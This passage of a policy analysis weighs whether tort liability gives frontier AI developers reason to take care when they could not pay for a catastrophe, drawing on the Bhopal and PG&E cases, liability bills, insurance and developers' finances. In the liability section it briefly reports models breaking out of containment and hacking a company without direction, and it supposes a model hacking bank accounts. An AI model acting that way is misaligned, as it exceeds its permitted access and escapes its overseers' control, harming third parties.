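Fires in 2007 cost a neighbouring utility, San Diego Gas & Electric, about $2.4 billion in claims under the same strict rule. It survived and then built a network of weather stations, strengthened its lines and began switching off power in dangerous winds. This suggests that liability can lead a company to take more care if its first disaster is small enough to survive. One example cannot establish this, and the company also serves a much smaller area than its neighbour.

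PG&E became far more cautious after its bankruptcy filing. In October 2019 it cut off power to more than two million people to avoid starting fires. Claims from new fires would have ranked ahead of claims from the old ones, so the company and its creditors had a strong reason to prevent more fires. Some of this caution cost PG&E little because its customers bore the losses from spoiled food and closed businesses. A company that is strictly liable for one kind of harm may reduce it by causing another kind that it does not have to pay for.

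In 2019 California also created a $21 billion fund for future wildfire claims, financed half by customers and half by utility shareholders. Like the nuclear pool, it spreads the cost of one company's accident among several, but the utilities start paying into it before a fire.

### Bhopal and the distant parent

In December 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical, escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. Several thousand people died within days. Indian officials eventually recognised more than 5,000 deaths and over 500,000 injuries, and some estimates of the death toll exceed 15,000.

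The Bhopal plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9 per cent of this subsidiary, and Indian investors, including state institutions, owned the rest. The subsidiary could not have paid for the harm caused by the 1984 gas leak. The parent had assets of about $10 billion, so India sued it in New York for $3.3 billion. In 1986 an American judge ruled that Indian courts should hear the case. Those courts never reached a final decision on whether the parent was liable for the leak at its subsidiary's plant. In 1989 Union Carbide and the Indian government settled all the claims for $470 million, of which the subsidiary paid about $45 million.

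Union Carbide settled India's claims over the 1984 Bhopal gas leak for $470 million in 1989. This was about a seventh of what India had sought, and less than $1,000 for each person who was later compensated. Victims and the Indian state bore the rest of the losses. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused the government's request to make the company pay more.

Union Carbide benefited from its corporate structure and its distance from the victims, not from insolvency. It could have paid much more than the $470 million settlement. Victims would have had to show that the parent controlled the plant, in courts that had never handled a case of this size and usually awarded low damages. They also needed money quickly. While the case went on, Union Carbide sold businesses and paid large sums to its shareholders to fight off a takeover, until it promised an Indian court that it would keep $3 billion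 of assets available. Removing limited liability would have removed only the need to prove the parent's control. The victims would still have had to collect from an American company through an Indian court.

The plant was losing money and had cut staff, and its safety precautions had deteriorated. On the night of the leak, the refrigeration unit for cooling the chemical was off, the flare for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the equipment for neutralising the gas could not handle the amount released. Inspectors from the parent company had warned in 1982 of serious hazards. Union Carbide has always argued that a worker caused the leak deliberately, but many investigators reject this claim. Even if it were true, working safety equipment should have reduced the harm.

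The company's structure may have encouraged this neglect, since the parent could expect to lose only part of what a disaster would cost. But local officials had also allowed crowded settlements to grow beside the plant, and the state had few factory inspectors. In August 1985 a different chemical leaked from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia and sent about 135 people to hospital. The parent owned that plant outright and faced American courts, so a subsidiary with limited assets and a distant legal system cannot explain all of the company's failures. The West Virginia plant had better alarms and back-up equipment, as the theory predicts for a place where lawsuits cost more, but American regulation and higher wages could also explain the difference.

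### Who paid, and why the firms were careless

The four companies differed greatly in how much of the harm they could have paid for.

| Company | Resources before the disaster | Cost or claims | What limited the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | Net assets of 2.5 trillion yen | 23.4 trillion yen or more | The company's assets, until the state stepped in |
| BP | Market value of about $180 billion | About $65 billion | Nothing that mattered in the end |
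| PG&E | Market value of about $25 billion | Over $30 billion | The company's assets |
| Union Carbide | Parent's assets of about $10 billion | $3.3 billion sought | Corporate structure, jurisdiction and the settlement |

Statutory limits on liability were a poor guide to who paid for an accident. BP paid nearly a thousand times its cap, and TEPCO, whose liability was unlimited, could not pay what it owed. A company's formal liability mattered less than its assets, whether a court could reach them, and whether the government thought the company too important to close.

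This evidence doesn't show that any of the firms was careless because it expected to avoid paying for the damage. BP is the clearest counterexample, because it could pay and still made mistakes that any prudent owner would have wanted to prevent. At TEPCO and PG&E, moral hazard would have made accidents more likely, but so would misjudged risks, weak regulators and pressure to save money, which also affect solvent companies. If those other causes were enough to produce the accidents, making shareholders pay would have improved compensation more than safety.

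The cases do not rule out moral hazard either. A company seldom records that it skipped a precaution because its victims would bear the loss. Its managers may not think in those terms. They may approve the projects with the best expected return and leave out of the calculation any harm that the company could not pay for. An investigator would then find an ordinary budget decision that looks the same as cost-cutting at a firm that could pay for the harm.

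Cases chosen because a disaster happened also cannot show whether firms with few assets have more catastrophes, because researchers would need to count the firms that never had a catastrophe as well. Many small drillers, chemical plants and utilities that could not have paid for a catastrophe never had one, while BP was able to pay for the one it had.

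## What the law would make AI developers pay

A company's lack of money weakens its incentive to take care only if the law would make it pay. If nobody could win a claim against a frontier AI developer, it would have no reason to fear damages, whether it had $5 million in assets or $500 billion. Doubt about whether a claim would succeed also weakens the incentive. If the company with the hazardous plant expected to lose in court only half the time, it would halve its spending on care and double the risk, just as it would if it had an even chance of a rescue.

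### The rules that already apply

In the United States, state courts make most tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. They must take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, including strangers as well as customers. The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses and emotional distress. If a cyberattack froze bank payments and did billions of dollars of harm, much of that harm could therefore go uncompensated.

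Product liability lets people sue the maker of a defective product, sometimes without proving that the maker was careless. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer go ahead. The company then agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling.

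Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. They consider how great the danger is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that frontier AI might qualify because only a few firms develop it and the risks could be unusually large. But courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they seldom apply the rule to manufacturers that have already sold the dangerous object.

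The likely result depends on how the disaster happens.

| How the harm happens | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses a released model | Possible if the misuse was foreseeable and the safeguards were poor | Possible if the model counts as a product and its design was defective | Unlikely |
| A released model malfunctions | Likely to apply to injury and property damage | Strongest here, if the model counts as a product | Unlikely |
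| A model escapes during internal use | Likely to apply | Probably does not apply, since the developer sold nothing | Uncertain, but more plausible because the developer still had control |

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. In a case like this, the developer cannot blame a user, and a court applying negligence law would ask whether the developer's containment measures were reasonable.

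Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a malfunction in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. A California law already bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. The court would instead look at what the developer did before releasing the model.

Liability is least certain for misuse, because someone other than the developer chose to do the harm. Courts increasingly treat that person's act as ending the developer's responsibility only if the developer could not have foreseen it. Developers' own warnings make it harder to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan notes that in June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Even so, some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought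 such liability would be bad for society. States could similarly disagree about whether AI developers are liable for foreseeable misuse.

### What victims would have to prove

Under negligence law, victims must first prove breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Courts give weight to industry standards and expert witnesses, but many of the leading experts have close ties to the companies. Ramakrishnan proposes letting juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour is plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide. Courts already allow this inference for some accidents that rarely happen without negligence, but have not yet adopted it as a general rule for AI.

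Victims must then prove causation by showing that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had been careful. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test with a 30 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The victims would lose under the usual standard of proof, because the test would probably have missed the fault. Weil sees this as a serious weakness of negligence law, because it is hard to trace how a missing test led to a particular action by an opaque model.

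Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. They did so for people with cancers caused by asbestos, who could not show whose fibres had made them ill. In the 1998 case *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer causation when a careless act increases the risk of a certain kind of accident and such an accident then happens. On that view, the skipped test might be enough for a jury to infer causation, so the outcome would be uncertain for both the developer and its victims.

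Some developers could also make causation harder to prove by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If a criminal uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer's records may show what happened. But anyone can run a copy of a published model privately, so victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, the incentive is somewhat weaker because a court might find such a release careless.

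Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for harm on an enormous scale because they think full liability would be unfair or socially undesirable. A developer that causes a very large disaster may therefore owe less than the full cost of the harm, even if it has the assets to pay more.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Weil argues that developers of at least the most dangerous AI systems should pay for the harm their systems cause, even when the developers weren't negligent. As Ramakrishnan describes the argument, a court deciding a negligence case looks for a precaution that the developer should have taken. Some AI disasters may come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. The court would then find no such precaution, so the developer could release the model without having to pay for the harm.

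Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model can itself be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. A developer that said it could not prevent its model's dangerous behaviour would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case of a developer trying this defence against a claim about a model's dangerous misbehaviour. OpenAI, for example, has instead argued that it tested its model thoroughly.

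This is a good answer to the claim that negligence law cannot cover such disasters, but part of Weil's argument still holds. If a jury decides that releasing the model was reasonable, the developer pays nothing for the danger that remained, which is the weakness Shavell found in negligence.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns benefits that developers cannot charge for. A developer earns almost nothing when its model tells someone the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever anyone used such an answer to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse far too often. Weil would subsidise useful AI to address this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about a particular answer, since the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered.

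The objection is strong for everyday uses, so some scholars would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is clearly dangerous, but one that only finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. Lawmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by basing the rule on the size of the harm instead.

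### Which rule works better when the developer cannot pay?

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives when they could become insolvent. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose between three safety programmes, and a disaster would do $200 billion of harm. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
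|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if that satisfied a court, because paying $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than an expected $60 million. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives a developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes.

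The example supports this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one, which is best for society. If a court required the comprehensive programme, compliance would cost $200 million, and the developer would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. It would need about $30 billion in assets before complying became cheaper. Under strict liability, it would need $37.5 billion before it chose the comprehensive programme. A negligence rule therefore helps when developers could pay for a sizeable part of the harm, or when courts demand less than the best care, as the basic model predicted.

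Neither rule can do much about a catastrophe whose damages far exceed what the developer can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should supplement regulation, and that governments forced to choose between them should probably choose regulation. Besides the limit on what companies can pay, they point out that the law develops slowly because cases take years and most settle before judgment. Liability also leaves over-optimistic developers to judge their own risks.

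A negligence standard may discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a record of known risks can help victims in court. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that strict liability for some risks might solve this problem. By 2026 Ramakrishnan was more doubtful, since a developer that knew of a danger could still face punitive damages under strict liability. Requiring companies to test their models and publish the results would address the problem more directly.

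### Insurance, and the case for limiting liability

Ramakrishnan warns that general-purpose models have so many possible misuses that developers could neither foresee them all nor easily insure against them. In 2012 California's Supreme Court gave a similar reason for refusing to make the manufacturer of a non-defective part pay for dangers in other companies' products. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raised the related concern that manufacturers and insurers of driverless cars cannot predict liability costs unless they can predict how courts will apply the rules. Clearer rules would help with AI too, but they would not supply accident records like those insurers use to price car insurance.

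Other proposals would limit developers' liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies under government oversight and, in return, gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball's separate draft of a federal statute would replace the states' differing rules for developers with one national framework but preserve state common law, including negligence. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers that publish certain technical information from some claims over errors by professionals who use their AI.

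Shielding developers from liability if they meet good safety standards could be better than relying on liability that doesn't deter them because they couldn't pay the damages. The shield would give them a reason to comply. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers would then have less reason to exceed the standards. Those standards could soon be out of date, since knowledge of AI safety is still at an early stage.

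### What the fines are worth

State laws on frontier AI impose duties on developers before any disaster occurs, but their fines are small. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

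A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the $1 billion of damage in California's definition. The comparison somewhat understates the fine's effect, because a state can impose it without waiting for a disaster. A developer certain to pay $1 million for breaking a rule would have as much reason to obey as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $1 billion. But if breaking the rule were worth $50 million a year to the developer, deterring it would take a much larger fine, or fines for many separate violations. The state laws may matter more in court after an accident, because judges often treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence.

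European fines can be much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which would go to public authorities rather than to victims.

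European victims will rely on national law and a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, a question that American courts have left open. Victims must prove a defect but not carelessness, and courts may presume the defect or its causal role when the technical evidence is too difficult. Only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover property used exclusively for business, so it would leave out much of the damage from an attack on companies or infrastructure. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so negligence rules still differ between countries.

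### Proposals to change the debt

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make developers pay more, the latest of which were still drafts or newly introduced bills in early October 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to Hawley's office, it would classify AI systems as products, which would settle whether product liability applies. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) that a business using someone else's AI could ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer was available and solvent. Victims might therefore still be able to sue that business if the developer could not pay.

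Narrower proposals followed the hacking incidents of 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley planned to hold companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. He also warned that prosecutors might struggle to prove criminal intent under laws written for human hackers.

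A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents harm them (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties harmed this way are involuntary creditors.

Other federal proposals combine new duties with limits on state law. In September 2026 a group of senators was negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their most advanced products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would also let the government block unsafe releases and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text. A bill that overrode only state AI statutes would leave negligence claims in place, while a broader one could remove them. An earlier Senate draft, the Trump America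 AI Act, would impose a duty of care but might leave states considerable room to apply their general laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has gone furthest with a model bill for state legislatures. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) argues that developers should face the same liability rule as people who carry out other extremely dangerous activities. The model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable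 catastrophes for five years. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

If several developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full damages from any one of them. This would help when the company most at fault was bankrupt, but it could also discourage a rich developer from letting poorer ones build on its models.

The model bill would also extend liability to parent companies, but only if they had day-to-day authority over the development or release of AI models. Passive investors and board members without that authority would keep their protection. This resembles the *Bestfoods* test for polluters, and a parent could avoid liability by taking the profits and leaving the daily decisions to its subsidiary. The bill does not require developers to hold minimum assets or insurance, so a developer that already could not pay for a catastrophe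 would owe more without putting any more of its own assets at risk.

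## Whether AI developers could pay, and whether that shapes what they do

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Cristian Trout tried to work out which AI developers could not pay for a large accident by asking whether each would go bankrupt if it suddenly owed $20 billion in damages. Trout chose that figure because it is about the most accident cover that any single company seems able to buy, not because it is an estimate of what a disaster would cost.

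### Trout's test

Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid a $20 billion bill. In mid-2025 each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought a bill that size would plausibly bankrupt many start-ups and leave their victims only partly compensated. Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models, had yearly revenue of about $30 million and a valuation of about $6 billion. Cohere had revenue of about $100 million, and Imbue had less than $10 million.

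Anthropic's and OpenAI's ability to pay was harder to judge. Anthropic had yearly revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion, and investors valued it at $300 billion. Trout thought either company might raise the money after an accident, but frightened investors might rush to sell instead.

Trout considered Elon Musk's xAI safer than most start-ups, because Musk was worth about $374 billion and the company might own some $4 billion of computer chips. The chips would cover only a fifth of what the company would owe. Musk could choose whether to pay the rest, since limited liability would protect his other property.

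### The same test at the end of 2026

Anthropic's financial position has changed most. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). (An S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public.) Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its share sale in November raised more than $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026). If all of that went to the company, it has around $200 billion, ten times the bill in Trout's test.

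OpenAI is in a weaker position to pay. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), but it had raised only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted and had postponed its IPO until 2027 (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*). If OpenAI struggles to raise $20 billion when nothing has gone wrong, it may be unable to do so after a disaster.

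The older companies can pay out of profits. Alphabet made about $130 billion in 2025 and Meta about $60 billion, while Microsoft made about $100 billion in the year to June 2025. A $20 billion bill would cost each of them two to four months' profit.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and raised $85.7 billion by selling shares that summer. If xAI is still a separate subsidiary, limited liability protects SpaceX, its shareholder, as it would any parent company. Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, which is less than $20 billion.

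The table extends the test to larger bills. It assumes that victims win their claims and that the developer's business survives the accident.

| Developer | Main resources | Could it pay $20 billion? | $100 billion? | $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yearly profit of about $130 billion | Yes | Yes | Possibly, by selling new shares |
| Microsoft | Yearly profit of about $100 billion | Yes | Yes | Possibly, by selling new shares |
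| Meta | Yearly profit of about $60 billion | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Anthropic | Around $200 billion on hand | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| OpenAI | Investors' willingness to supply more money | Probably | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| xAI | SpaceX's willingness to pay | Probably | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| Mistral | Valuation below $20 billion | No | No | No |

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares a possible AI catastrophe with Hurricane Katrina (about $125 billion of damage) and the coronavirus pandemic (an estimated $16 trillion in costs to the United States), and argues that no AI company could pay for harm on that scale. This is clearly right about the pandemic, but Alphabet could pay for the hurricane with about a year's profit. Inability to pay is therefore mainly a problem with small developers when the harm is $20 billion, and with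 every developer when it reaches many trillions.

Some developers also have rich shareholders. Amazon had committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment, and Google holds a large stake. After a trillion-dollar accident, both could lose their stakes but would owe victims nothing more as shareholders.

### Why a valuation is not money for victims

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The share price depends mostly on the future profits investors expect, and it can change very quickly. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company lost about $260 billion in value within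 hours, without any accident.

A disaster could destroy a developer's expected profits just when victims needed compensation, because customers might leave and governments might ban the model. Much of what remained would be hard to sell. Trout points out that a start-up's main assets are its staff and their know-how, and that Californian law lets staff leave for a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft. The model would also be valuable, but perhaps not if it had caused the disaster.

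A developer can turn its valuation into compensation only by selling new shares, or the whole business, after an accident. OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion, could still pay $20 billion if the accident destroyed 98 per cent of its value, and $100 billion if it destroyed 92 per cent. It could pay $1 trillion only if it lost no more than 20 per cent.

Victims would also have to share the money with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a bankrupt developer cancelled such contracts, its suppliers could claim compensation for part of the lost business. Suppose victims are owed $1 trillion, suppliers claim $300 billion, and the company has $200 billion left. Ordinary creditors share in proportion to their claims, so the victims would receive about $154 billion.

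### What insurers cover, and the largest bill so far

Insurance would add little to what a developer could pay after a catastrophe. Trout found that developers' existing policies probably cover the kinds of accident seen by 2025, partly because courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. But these policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake, so if a policy has a $5 million limit per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

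Insurers have since begun to exclude AI by name. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that removes generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such filings. Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but these cover at most about $50 million, a four-hundredth of the bill in Trout's test. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

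They also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses use, so one fault could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. The advice makes sense for insurers, but it would give customers more reason to seek compensation from the developer. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

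No developer has yet paid for an AI catastrophe. The largest known payment over how a company built its models is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). Older companies have paid more for other conduct. Meta, then called Facebook, paid a $5 billion penalty over users' privacy in 2019.

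The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. American law allows up to $150,000 per work if the copying was wilful, so the maximum was about $72 billion, more than investors had valued the company at a few months earlier. The plaintiffs therefore had reason to accept less, since an award that large would have bankrupted Anthropic and they could not have collected it in full. Because Anthropic could afford the settlement, the case is weak evidence of how it would weigh a risk of damages it could not pay.

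### What the owners could lose

Because a company's valuation includes franchise value, it is a better guide to what owners fear losing than to what victims could collect. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the closing price on its first day of trading. If an accident did $1 trillion of harm and destroyed the company, its shareholders would lose more than the victims, even though the victims would collect only a fraction of their losses. The basic model would then predict that the company would take plenty of care.

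This is a serious objection to using the solvency test to judge incentives, and Trout makes a similar point about future profits. The objection is weaker for small developers, whose owners have much less to lose. It also fails if the company could do great harm and survive, perhaps because victims could not prove their case or because the government rescued it.

Large future profits can also make a developer less careful, because its owners could lose them by falling behind a competitor as well as through an accident. If a month of testing cuts the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.1 percentage points but raises the chance of losing the market by 1 percentage point, an owner who cares only about the company's value will skip the testing, however valuable the company is.

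### Other explanations for taking risks

Weil treats inability to pay as the industry's main problem, as did Trout's earlier work. Friedman lists it alongside competition and slow regulation. In 2025 Trout concluded, to his or her own surprise, that other causes matter at least as much. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research. Both explanations can support compulsory insurance, so that interest does not clearly favour either one. But under Trout's newer view, rich developers as well as poor ones have a reason to buy insurance.

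Trout argues that competition encourages developers to prevent small, frequent failures and neglect rare, large ones. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company that fixes this gains business, but they cannot see that a company has reduced the risk of a pandemic. Start-ups also need rapid growth to keep their investors, so they may think they are more likely to fail by falling behind than by losing a huge lawsuit.

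Some developers describe their own position this way. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he held back on AI and robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Anthropic told investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. These statements fit the competition explanation but are not strong evidence for it. A company that was careless because victims would bear the losses would be unlikely to tell investors so, and competition would be a more respectable reason to give.

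Another possible reason companies do too little basic safety research is that competitors can copy it. This does not explain why a company would rush the tests of its own model, since competitors gain little from those tests.

Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor, and the case began to reveal embarrassing facts about both companies. They settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear companies, which feared for the whole industry. A disaster at one AI developer could similarly drive customers away from all of them and bring stricter laws, and the careless company would bear only part of the harm.

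Finally, Trout thinks that overconfident developers may misjudge the danger because nobody in the industry has experienced a major accident. The more people can take a dangerous step alone, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it, even if they all mean well. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If six developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a disastrous model is safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 26 per cent. Giving all six more money to pay damages would lower that chance only if it led them to check more carefully.

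Trout supports these explanations with press reports of rushed safety tests and with OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers do too little about safety, but inability to pay would also lead them to do too little.

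Rich companies that behave the same way are better evidence of whether being unable to pay explains the behavior. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, describing the release as experimental, about three weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. Google could have paid a $20 billion bill many times over. Moral hazard could still arise from disasters too large for even Google to pay for, but competition is a simpler explanation for its haste.

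### Would $20 billion in cash change anything?

Trout also imagines that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Musk would not act much differently, and Trout concludes that much more than inability to pay shapes what they do.

The gut feeling is probably right, but it does not support the conclusion. In the earlier example of the hazardous plant, the risk is inversely proportional to the owners' possible loss. OpenAI's owners already had $300 billion to lose in 2025. By the same formula, having another $20 billion at stake would have cut the risk by only about 6 per cent, and another $80 billion by about 21 per cent. Someone who accepts Shavell's model should therefore also expect Altman to behave much as before.

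The experiment would reveal more at a small developer. By the same formula, adding $20 billion to a company worth $6 billion, as Mistral was in mid-2025, should cut the risk by 77 per cent. If its managers still changed nothing, inability to pay would look like a poor explanation of their behaviour. Raising that much money might also put the company out of business, in which case the risk would fall because the company had closed.

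The experiment also treats a company's money as if it belonged to the person in charge. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. A leader without shares may care a great deal about reputation, power or the public good, but will not personally bear the company's losses.

Anthropic has come close to carrying out the experiment. Its valuation has risen from about $60 billion in mid-2025 to well over $1 trillion, and it now holds several times the cash that Trout imagined. If safety depended mainly on how much the owners could lose, Anthropic should have become much more careful for any given level of danger. It is hard to tell whether it has, because over the same period its models became far more capable and its competitors and the law changed.

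### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to pay | Developers take more care when their owners have more to lose | Rich and poor developers take the same risks with similar models |
| Competition | Developers test less when a rival catches up, and welcome limits that bind everyone | Developers with a long lead hurry just as much |
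| Copying of safety research | Developers neglect methods that rivals can copy, but guard their own systems well | Developers also neglect precautions that benefit only themselves |
| Overconfidence | Developers expect less harm than well-informed outsiders do, and take more care after a near miss | Their private forecasts are as gloomy as outsiders', but they take the risks anyway |

Researchers would need to know how long each company tests its models, how much computing power it uses for safety, and what its staff privately forecast. They would learn most from a change in the law, as the studies of polluters did. For example, a law that made parent companies liable for their subsidiaries would increase what SpaceX could lose through xAI but would hardly affect Anthropic. If xAI then tested its models for longer and Anthropic did not, that would be evidence that liability matters. But there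 are so few leading developers that any one such difference could be a coincidence.

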